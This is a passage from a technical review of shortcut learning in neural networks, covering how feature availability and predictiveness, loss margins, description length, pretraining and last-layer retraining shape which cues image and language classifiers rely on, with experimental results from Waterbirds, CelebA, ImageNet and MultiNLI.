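x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factors α_s and α_c set availability, because a larger factor enlarges a feature's signal without making it more informative.

Some use of the shortcut is reasonable, since the best classifier combines both features. If the core feature is 90% predictive, the shortcut is 85% predictive, and their correlation within each class is 0.6, as in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best classifier. They scored the network's answers on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, from −1 (core feature alone) to 1 (shortcut alone), and subtracted the best classifier's score to get the shortcut bias.

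Eight-layer ReLU networks preferred the more available of two equally predictive features. When the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. With a shortcut signal 64 times as large as the core signal, and predictivities of 85% for the shortcut and 90% for the core feature, the bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. Networks also favoured the shortcut when Hermann and colleagues kept the signals equally large but passed the core feature through more random nonlinear layers than the shortcut before adding it to the input.

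Networks without a nonlinear activation function showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. The scale of a feature does not change the best linear classifier's predictions, because a weight 64 times smaller cancels a signal 64 times larger. Gradient descent still learns the larger signal first, so a linear network needs enough training to reach that classifier.

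### Circles, squares and birds

A feature can be more available in an image because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions and used their colours to encode the shortcut and the core feature. ResNet18 relied more on the circle as its area grew from one to five times that of the square. At four times the area, it relied too much on the circle even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

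They then resampled Waterbirds so that the bird's appearance was 99% predictive, and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where it matched the bird and fell sharply on pictures where it didn't. The best possible classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. They found a similar result with faces labelled "attractive" or not, where smiling was the other feature.

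Networks relied more on the bird when Hermann and colleagues enlarged it, or when they blurred the background, turned it grey, added noise to it or removed patches of it. These results support the idea that backgrounds influence networks partly because of their size and colour. But blurring a background or removing patches of it can also make land harder to tell from water, so tests on photographs separate availability from predictivity less cleanly than tests on artificial data.

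### Strength multiplied by reliability

For two-layer networks of infinite width, Hermann and colleagues calculated how sensitive the learned function is to the scale of each of two features. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network the feature with the larger product αμ has the greater influence. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the core feature 90%, the shortcut has the greater influence once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as large as the core feature's. The calculation gives the direction of the bias but not its size. It also assumes that each class is tightly clustered and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative. Hermann and colleagues call the bias inevitable in such networks, but these approximations cannot establish that.

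*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar rule for the start of training. If β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and core signals, and the shortcut agrees with the label in a share a of the examples, the network learns the shortcut faster when

β_s (2a − 1) > β_c

The factor 2a − 1 is the share of examples where the shortcut agrees with the label minus the share where it doesn't. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time needs a signal 1.11 times as strong as the core feature's, while one that is right 60% of the time needs a signal five times as strong.

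The same factor determines how fast the shortcut grows early in training in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model. When 5% of the examples are exceptions to the shortcut, its weight initially grows at 90% of the rate it would without exceptions. Exceptions therefore slow the shortcut only slightly at first, though they later drive the learning of the core feature.

A rule of this kind implies a threshold below which the shortcut has no early advantage over the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found something like this threshold when both features were parities and the shortcut used fewer bits. The time a network needed to learn the core parity barely changed until the correlation between the shortcut and the label reached a certain level, then rose steeply. They suggest that this is partly because the shortcut's gradient exceeds the core feature's only when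 the correlation is strong enough. A shortcut almost as complex as the core feature still slowed learning considerably.

### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Availability has a close counterpart in the theory of spectral bias. Under a fixed neural tangent kernel, a pattern's eigenvalue sets how fast a network learns it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts correspond to the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analyse a linear network, whose kernel is K(x, x′) = x · x′, on data that form clusters. Cluster k contains a share π_k of the examples, which scatter around its centre μ_k with variance σ_k² in every direction. Each eigenfunction is a linear function x · v for some direction v of length 1, and its eigenvalue is

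λ = S + Σ π_k (μ_k · v)², where S = Σ π_k σ_k²

The scatter S is the same for every direction. The other term is large when v points towards clusters that contain many examples.

Suppose 90% of the examples lie in two equal clusters, one unit to the left and right of the origin, and the other 10% lie in two clusters one unit above and below it. The right and upper clusters are labeled +1 and the others −1. With S = 0.5, the horizontal pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and the vertical one 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the network learns the horizontal pattern 2.3 times as fast.

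The imbalance remains after training. With a squared loss, the final weights are 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 on the horizontal coordinate and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 on the vertical one. A weight on the vertical coordinate helps only with the 10% of examples in the upper and lower clusters, but it adds scatter to the output for every example. If the clusters are tight, with S = 0.01, the final weights are 0.99 and 0.91, and the common pattern has almost no advantage. These weights do not depend on lazy training, because they define the linear function with the lowest squared loss on the whole distribution.

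To test the idea on nonlinear networks, Lim and colleagues measured how closely different labellings of the training data align with the leading eigenvectors of a network's actual kernel. On digits whose colour matched the label 95% of the time, labelling by colour scored 0.098 higher than the true labelling, with a variation of 0.013 across five runs. The maximum possible score is 1. Labelling by a corner patch also aligned better when the patch was larger.

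The evidence from photographs is weaker. For a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds with cross-entropy, the difference was 0.015, with a variation of 0.045. Lim and colleagues also chose the "shortcut" labelling using the network's predictions on the test set. This labelling counts a picture as a waterbird only if it shows a waterbird on water. The network's predictions matched it about 83% of the time and matched the true labelling about 82% of the time.

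Unequal class sizes complicate the comparison further. In a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, a network trained from scratch at first classified every picture as a landbird, the larger class. Labels based on the background then aligned less well with the kernel than the true labels did, although the trained network's predictions were closer to the background labels. A large eigenvalue may therefore reflect the most common class as well as a visual shortcut.

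### Do large margins cause shortcuts?

Another explanation is the logistic loss. Training with it pushes a linear classifier that can fit every training label towards the largest margin relative to the size of its weights. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this preference for large margins makes models rely on shortcuts even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

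In their example, one input value is the label itself, another is a shortcut multiplied by 10, and the remaining 298 are random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. A classifier that used only the first value would always be right. But after 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples, logistic regression classified all of them correctly and fewer than 40% of the test examples.

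A rough calculation shows why large margins can favour the shortcut. Suppose there are 2,000 training examples, of which 10 are exceptions to the shortcut, and 1,000 noise values. A classifier that uses the feature that copies the label needs a weight of 1 on it for a margin of 1. The shortcut's signal is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 on it gives a margin of 1 on ordinary examples and −1 on the exceptions. The classifier can raise the ten exceptions' margins by 2 by memorizing their noise, which takes many small weights whose squares add up to about 4 × 10/1,000 = 0.04. The squares of all the weights then add up to 0.05, compared with 1 for copying the label. The noise weights also shift the other margins at random, and correcting for this raises the total, but it stays below 1. The memorized noise doesn't help on new exceptions, so the classifier follows the shortcut on them.

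Puli and colleagues prove that the largest-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut's signal is large enough and the noise values sufficiently outnumber the exceptions. The theorem does not specify the necessary ratio. It may not cover their experiment, which has 298 noise values and about 100 exceptions, in which case slow training could explain part of the result.

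As a remedy, they propose losses that are lowest at a moderate margin and rise again beyond it. If every example has the same margin and there are more examples than inputs, a linear classifier on their data can use only the core feature. They tested four such losses on standard benchmarks. One was spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced to counter gradient starvation and which adds a penalty on the squared output. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over two runs. "Group labels" means that the researchers chose the training settings with the help of labelled groups, and "class labels" that they did without them:

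| Dataset | Ordinary loss, group labels | Four new losses, group labels | Ordinary loss, class labels | Four new losses, class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The gains are consistent across datasets, but they do not show that large margins were the original cause. With the ordinary loss, changing only the learning rate and the penalty on large weights shifted worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 percentage points. Puli and colleagues also attribute this to margins, since those settings can stop margins from growing, but other explanations are possible.

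Lim and colleagues reply that large margins cannot be the only cause. They prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one produced by a squared loss. A squared loss penalizes outputs that are too large, so it doesn't reward ever larger margins. Yet in their clustered data, it still gives the common pattern more influence. Their ResNet-18 results were also similar with cross-entropy, squared loss and spectral decoupling, although they did not tune the penalty for each dataset as Puli and colleagues did.

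Other work supports the reply. Hermann and colleagues trained all their networks with a squared loss and still found a shortcut bias. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies linear regression, where there is no margin to enlarge. In that setting, reliance on the shortcut depends on the strength of regularization, how much the shortcut varies overall, and how much of that variation remains once the core feature is known.

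The two theoretical results are compatible because they concern different data. In Puli and colleagues' example, the core feature is free of noise, so with more examples than inputs, a squared loss has a single minimum, at which the classifier reproduces the label. Changing the loss therefore removes the shortcut. In Lim and colleagues' data, the clusters scatter, no linear rule fits exactly, and the loss is lower when the classifier favours the common pattern. Photographs are probably closer to the scattered case. A person may be able to label a bird perfectly from its appearance, but a network has to extract that appearance from pixels and never receives a noise-free version. Large margins are probably one of several causes of shortcuts.

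### A price in bits for each feature

The amount of data can change which feature a network uses. Marty and colleagues explain this with their two-part description length, treating a network as if it chose the model with the smallest total. Stating the model takes L bits. Stating each label with its help takes H + D bits on average, where H is the real uncertainty about the label given the input, and D is the excess that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. For N examples, the expected total is

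L + N(H + D)

The term NH is the same for every model, so the learner picks the model with the smallest L + N·D. With little data, L dominates and the learner picks a model with a small L. With more data, even a small difference in D can outweigh a large difference in L.

Marty and colleagues compare three kinds of model. One uses only a shortcut and another only the core feature. The third also uses cues that reveal which environment an example comes from, an environment being a source of data with its own relation between features and labels. This model predicts best on the training distribution but can fail in a new environment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortcut model has L = 200 and D = 0.30, the core model has L = 2,000 and D = 0.05, and the model with environment cues has L = 20,000 and D = 0. The totals are:

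| Examples N | Shortcut | Core feature | Environment cues | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,050 | 20,000 | shortcut |
| 7,200 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 20,000 | tie |
| 50,000 | 15,200 | 4,500 | 20,000 | core feature |
| 360,000 | 108,200 | 20,000 | 20,000 | tie |
| 1,000,000 | 300,200 | 52,000 | 20,000 | environment cues |

Two models tie when N equals the difference in L divided by the difference in D. The core model overtakes the shortcut at 1,800/0.25 = 7,200 examples, and the environment cues overtake the core model at 18,000/0.05 = 360,000. Between these sizes, the learner relies on the core feature. More data helps it stop relying on the shortcut but can later make it rely on less dependable cues.

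The window depends strongly on how rare the exceptions are. If the true label is certain, a rule that is right 95% of the time has an excess of about 0.29 bits per example, close to the value for the shortcut here. At 99%, the excess is only 0.08 bits, and the core model doesn't overtake the shortcut until about 58,000 examples. At 99.4%, there is no window, because the environment cues become the option with the fewest total bits before the core feature does.

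### Coloured digits and watermarks

To test the rule, Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or as 5 and above. The images came from two environments. Red marked high digits and green marked low ones in the first, and the colours were reversed in the second. Some versions also had a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a separate bank of patterns for each environment. A network that memorized the patterns could identify the environment and then infer the label from the colour.

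In one setup, the colour agreed with the label in 75% of the images and the digit always did. Networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to the digit as the training set grew. In the other, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label, and the digit was right 85% of the time. With 50 watermark patterns per environment, networks relied on the digit at intermediate training set sizes and on the watermark and colour at large ones. As predicted, networks switched to the digit earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from it later when there were more watermark patterns. Across all settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed training set sizes at which networks switched was 0.976.

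The prediction depends on how one measures L. Marty and colleagues trained a network on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative. After each round of training, they used the network to predict the next block of examples, then summed the loss above its final level. A feature therefore has a short description if a network learns it from few examples. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) had already used description length to compare the biases of sequence-processing networks, and notes that the measure captures speed of learning when the blocks are small.

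This makes the theory partly circular as an account of simplicity. It does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape, and it would count parity as complex because ordinary networks learn it slowly, even though a short program can compute it. The test was still informative, because each L came from a network that learned one feature alone, while the theory's predictions from these values were about which feature would win when several were present. The high correlation may partly reflect the large differences between the two setups.

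The theory also treats the features as separate alternatives, so it predicts abrupt switches, but the networks switched gradually and used a mixture of features near the switching point. Marty and colleagues tested only small networks on simple images, because measuring description length requires training many networks from scratch. The window would be hard to use in practice, because someone who wanted to stop collecting data at the right size would first need to know which features are core features and how long each takes to learn.

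### When training time is the limit

The description-length rule assumes that training continues until the network has settled on a model. In experiments with parities, Qiu and colleagues gave networks unlimited fresh examples, and the networks eventually learned the core parity perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. The rule predicts this result for unlimited data, but a network whose training stopped earlier would still have depended on the shortcut. When the experiments instead used functions that a network can learn one term at a time, the network learned parts of the shortcut and the core feature simultaneously.

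Paren varied both the availability and the predictive value of a parity, using its length to set availability. One parity had 8 bits and agreed with the label 85% of the time. The other had 6 to 12 bits and agreed 50% to 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 training examples, both the fully connected network and the transformer learned to use the better predictor in every combination, provided the transformer's training steps grew in proportion to the data.

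A harder dataset contained five parities, each longer and more predictive than the last. No network came close to perfect accuracy. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached about 78%, well above the best fully connected network. With more data, the fully connected networks were more accurate than the transformer, which often fitted even its training set less well despite having more training steps. More data therefore does not guarantee a switch to the most predictive feature if the network cannot learn that feature in the time available.

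### Pretraining changes what is easy

Availability depends on the network as well as the input, so earlier training can change it. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures in which most cats were dark and most dogs bright. A randomly initialised network relied on the colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, relied more on the animal. The true labels also aligned better with the pretrained network's kernel than the shortcut labels did. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of the core model, so that a network can switch to it with less data.

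Charles Lovering and co-workers reached a similar conclusion for language models in 2021. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), they found that one can predict a feature's influence on a model's decisions from how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence for it the later training data contain.

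## Shortcuts in trained image and language models

Researchers who construct their own data can set how predictive each feature is and how easy it is to extract, but in photographs and text both are fixed and usually unknown. Most studies of real data therefore cannot show whether a model relies on a superficial cue because the cue is easy to extract or only because it predicts the labels well. Their findings also differ on how heavily trained networks rely on such cues.

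### Texture against shape

For several years the standard example of a shortcut was texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters all over a picture. They combined photographs of objects from 16 categories with pictures of textures, using an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another. This produced 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each image to a category.

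Among the answers that matched either cue, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

Texture also predicts ImageNet labels well, so these results do not show that the networks used it because it was simple. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines. It still put the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They also repainted every training picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, so the same design can learn shape when texture stops being useful. The repainted pictures were harder to classify, which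 may mean that shape is harder to extract, but the experiment did not vary difficulty separately from predictive value.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes how texture bias was measured. The repainted textures still contained colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so the texture took up more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

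Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys its overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid destroys local shapes too. A smoothing filter removes fine texture but keeps most edges. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 ImageNet pictures. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures:

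| Observer | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

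Shuffling the small pieces of an image reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by almost three quarters. Shuffling leaves most of the texture in place, so the network was not classifying by texture alone. Modern training cut the loss in accuracy by almost half without changing the basic architecture, so the dependence on local shape comes partly from training. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, came closest to the human pattern.

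The columns are not strictly comparable, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, and some modern training methods use similar distortions. The table is good evidence against reliance on texture alone, but it does not show how much each cue matters.

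*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports more problems with the 2018 test. A network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The test also restricts the answers to a few categories. When CNNs could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of the conflicting images, the texture in 21%, and neither in most of them.

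Kim and colleagues' replacement test contains 6,000 images that isolate either a shape or a texture, and it scores how highly a network ranks the correct class. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the old one, where 0.5 means no preference. The result near 0.5 is partly due to the test's design, because Kim and colleagues chose classes and images in which both cues were easy to recognize. The test also never presents conflicting cues, so it measures which cues a network can use more than which one it would rely on. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, the more accurate networks were better at using both cues.

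The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ordinary photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Networks for ordinary photographs depended most on local shape, those for medical images more on colour, and those for aerial images more on texture. Colour often matters in diagnosis, and fields and residential areas differ in texture, so this pattern is consistent with networks mainly using whatever features predict the label. However, how easily networks can extract each feature could also vary between the domains.

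### A few spatial frequencies

Textures are repeating patterns, so one can also look for shortcuts in the spatial frequencies that make up an image. These are different from the frequencies of the function that a network computes.

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) first tested which spatial frequencies a classifier learns early. They made four artificial datasets, each with four classes. In each dataset, one class contained waves from a single frequency band, while the others mixed several bands. A ResNet18 always learned the single-band class first, even when its band was the highest of the four.

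This result is consistent with spectral bias. The total strength of the fine stripes in a picture is a second-degree polynomial in the pixel values, so a network can detect them with a slowly varying function. But the result shows that "low frequencies first" is a poor guide to which parts of a picture a classifier will use. The classifier's use of a frequency band depended on how clearly that band distinguished one class from the rest.

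Wang and colleagues removed one spatial frequency at a time from all the photographs of a class and recorded how much the loss rose. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had raised the loss most. A ResNet18 trained on ten ImageNet classes still recognized 80% of the zebras in these filtered photographs, but none of the wagons.

Testing frequencies one by one misses combinations that matter only together. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore sampled whole sets of frequencies, starting with large blocks and narrowing the search in stages. The search also made it practical to study all 1,000 ImageNet classes, in about nine days of computing instead of an estimated year. On the ten-class task, it found several small sets that the older method had missed:

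| Class | Recognized with all frequencies | With about 5%, chosen one by one | With about 5%, chosen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 70% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 76% |
| Airliner | 96% | 8% | 88% |
| Ox | 92% | 2% | 90% |
| Wagon | 80% | 0% | 0% |

High accuracy on the filtered pictures shows that a few frequencies are enough for the network to give the right answer, but the network may still use other information in a normal picture. Filtering can also push almost any picture towards one class. In the 2023 study, a network trained on repainted pictures recognized 98% of Siamese cats from their main frequencies, but it also labeled 55% of pictures from the other classes as Siamese cats when the researchers applied the same filter to them.

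The 2025 study classifies shortcuts only by how many pictures of a class the network still recognizes after filtering, so it does not exclude such cases. Its strongest example is the class "window screen", which a ResNet18 recognized in 66% of normal pictures and 94% of filtered ones. A picture made of only a few waves tends to look like a regular pattern of stripes, which may simply resemble a window screen.

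These shortcuts do harm on some tests but not on others. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 study, networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when tested on new photographs or on photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects. They did worse on the shortcut classes when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys, which lack the usual textures. If the shortcut classes were simply easier, that could explain the first result but not the reversal.

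A network can also rely heavily on such frequencies and still use the rest of the picture. CCT, a compact transformer, showed the most frequency shortcuts of the networks in the study. It matched a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with about 80% accuracy, and did better on corrupted ones, with 57.7% compared with 48.9%. For several of its shortcut classes, it was more accurate with the full picture than with the filtered one, so it was using other information too.

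Both studies attribute frequency shortcuts to simplicity bias. The results on artificial datasets support the idea that networks prefer differences that are easy to detect. The photograph experiments do not show whether networks use a feature because it is easy to detect or because it predicts the label well, since a zebra's stripes are both easy to detect and an excellent sign of a zebra.

### Retraining the last layer

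The last layer of a classifier computes weighted sums of the features that the earlier layers extract. A network may therefore misclassify a waterbird in a forest because its earlier layers never learned to extract the bird's features, or because its last layer gives those features too little weight.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network that relies on a shortcut has also learned the features needed to predict the label without it. They trained a network as usual, then replaced its last layer and kept the others fixed. They fitted the new layer by logistic regression on held-out examples, with equal numbers from every combination of label and shortcut feature, so that the shortcut no longer predicted the label. If the new layer does well, the earlier layers must already have contained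 the needed features.

The average accuracies here weight each group by its share of the training data:

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

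On Waterbirds, a standard network had extracted nearly everything it needed to recognize the birds. In a second test that supports this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7% without retraining. Even a network whose training set contained no mismatched pictures reached 94%, up from 38.4% with the backgrounds present.

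The network's scores for a picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. It therefore misclassified a waterbird on land when the forest affected the sum more than the bird did, even though it had detected features of both.

Low worst-group accuracy does not by itself prove that a network relies on a shortcut. In the same test, a network trained only on birds against grey scored 75.2% on the worst group of the normal test set, hardly better than the 73.8% of the network that did see the background shortcut. The first network could not have learned the shortcut from those pictures, so unfamiliar or cluttered backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy too.

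Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 reduced its use of texture less than training the whole network did. When shape and texture conflicted, the ordinary network chose the shape in 21.4% of images. Fitting a new last layer to the repainted pictures from Geirhos and colleagues raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on repainted pictures gave 81.4%. The ordinary network's earlier layers therefore contained some unused information about shape, but full training produced features much better suited to recognizing it.

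### How this fits with the synthetic results

These findings seem to conflict with the stacked-image experiments, in which networks ignored the photograph below the digit. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated that design and varied how often the digit disagreed with the label. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network scored 0% on mismatched pictures, consistent with Shah and colleagues' results. When the digit disagreed with the label in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained without the shortcut.

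This agrees with LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, in which networks learn the core feature because of the exceptions. In Waterbirds, 5% of the examples are exceptions, so one would expect networks trained on it to learn something about the birds.

How well a new last layer works also depends on the difficulty of the core feature. Even without exceptions in the original training, it worked well when the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well when the picture was a car or a truck. Shah and colleagues measured which features affected the network's answers, but earlier layers can encode a feature that has no effect on those answers. A network whose answers show extreme simplicity bias can therefore still contain richer features, though they become harder to recover as the core task becomes more difficult than the shortcut.

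### What pretraining contributes

The Waterbirds networks had another advantage over those in the synthetic experiments because they had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when the network had also trained on Waterbirds. For a larger network pretrained on more pictures, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. Networks that started from random weights were not competitive.

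Most of the ability to recognize the birds therefore came from ImageNet, where these backgrounds were not a shortcut for this task. The result shows that training on Waterbirds did not destroy that ability, but it is much weaker evidence that a network would learn the core feature if its training data contained a shortcut from the start.

The hair-colour, satellite-image and chest X-ray datasets are more informative on this point. Training on the dataset itself improved the features of every network that Izmailov and colleagues tested on them. The satellite images and X-rays look nothing like ImageNet photographs, so the networks had to learn much of what they needed from data that contained the shortcut.

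The X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung, and most of the positive images showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Retraining the last layer hardly helped on this task, and the researchers suggest that the original last layer already weighted the features well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it could improve performance on the worst group but left the network susceptible to the shortcut.

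Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, give a reason why some reliance on the shortcut can remain. In stacked pictures they replaced either the photograph or the digit with one from another example, and measured how far the output moved each time. If these changes are E_core and E_shortcut, the core feature's share of the influence is the average of

E_core / (E_core + E_shortcut)

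This share was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after retraining the last layer. A network trained on data without the shortcut reached 95.6%.

In most CNNs, the step before the last layer averages each feature over the whole picture. Chew and Wang found that a single feature often responded to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another. Averaging mixes the two responses into one number, so the last layer cannot reduce the digit's influence without also losing some information about the photograph. When they replaced the plain average with one that learned which places to emphasize, the core share rose to 95.2%, so most of the information had been available before the averaging step.

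### Why the core feature gets too little weight

If the bird's features are present, the last layer may give them so little weight because the network learned the background first. But the background also helped predict the label. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy, with groups weighted by their training proportions, from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some of this drop may come from fitting the new layer to a small sample, but some probably comes from giving up a cue that was right 95% of the time.

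Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Earlier studies had found that retraining the last layer helped even without deliberately balanced groups, which suggested that retraining was beneficial in itself. The 2025 study found no improvement when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data. The benefit came mainly from using data with more balanced groups.

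Balancing the classes can accidentally make a rare group more common. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures. Drawing equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, regardless of background, raises this share to 2.5%, because waterbirds are the smaller class. Retraining on such a sample gives pictures of waterbirds on land about twice as much influence.

This suggests that the low weight on the bird is largely a response to the data, since a new layer trained on data with the old proportions did no better. The result does not rule out that availability also matters, because gradient descent also fits the new layer and still learns strong signals faster. The study does count against one explanation based on large margins, because the new layer approached the largest-margin solution extremely slowly and its smallest margin was not closely related to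 its accuracy on the groups.

*Freeze then Train* (2022) also links the outcome to how well each feature predicts the label. In its theory and its experiments on stacked pictures, ordinary training improves the features for the core task when the core feature predicts the label with less noise than the shortcut does, and harms them when it predicts with more.

Lim and colleagues' kernel analysis provides evidence for availability. For a small convolutional network, they mapped which pixels most affected each of the kernel's patterns. On Waterbirds, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns fastest, depended mainly on the background. On CelebA, they depended on the background or the edges of the face more than on the hair. The background is therefore quick to learn as well as predictive. But in their theory, a pattern can have a large eigenvalue just because many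 examples share it, so even this result does not separate the effect of simplicity from that of frequency.

### Surface cues in text

Language models can also rely on superficial patterns. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Izmailov and colleagues list word overlap among the shortcuts earlier researchers found in such tasks. A model that uses this shortcut might decide that "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge", because the sentences contain the same words.

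The MultiNLI dataset of sentence pairs has another such cue. Words such as "no" and "never" appear more often in the second sentence when it contradicts the first. Kirichenko and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on this dataset and on CivilComments, where mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are correlated with the label "toxic". Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by about 9 percentage points on MultiNLI and 15 on CivilComments. BERT had therefore learned more about the meaning of the texts than its original answers showed.

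The gain on MultiNLI was about half the gain on Waterbirds. BERT may have learned less of what it needed to compare the sentences, or the task may be harder, since average accuracy was only about 82%. Izmailov and colleagues report that pretraining was crucial for good results on MultiNLI, as it was for images.

A negation word is a simple feature by almost any measure, because a model only has to detect its presence, but it also helps predict the label in the training data. These experiments show that BERT uses the word as a shortcut, but not that it does so because the word is simple, since they do not compare BERT's reliance on the word with the reliance that its predictive value would justify. Charles Lovering and co-workers came closer, because they considered ease of extraction as well as predictive evidence. BERT is also far smaller than current language models, so results from BERT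 are weak evidence of how heavily those models rely on the same words.

Reward models raise the same question about length and style. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers then use its scores to train a language model. In the usual design, if one answer scores Δ more than another, the model gives it a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

of being the one that people choose. Suppose that people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A reward model that matches its data should then score the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A preference of that size for long answers would reflect the people who made the choices and would not be evidence of simplicity bias.

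A consistently larger gap would mean that the model relies on length more than its data justify. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as too few examples of good short answers. A stronger test would hold the predictive value of length fixed while varying how hard the other signs of quality are to extract. If the reward model relied more on length when those signs were harder to extract, availability would be part of the cause.

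## Methods that make networks use more features

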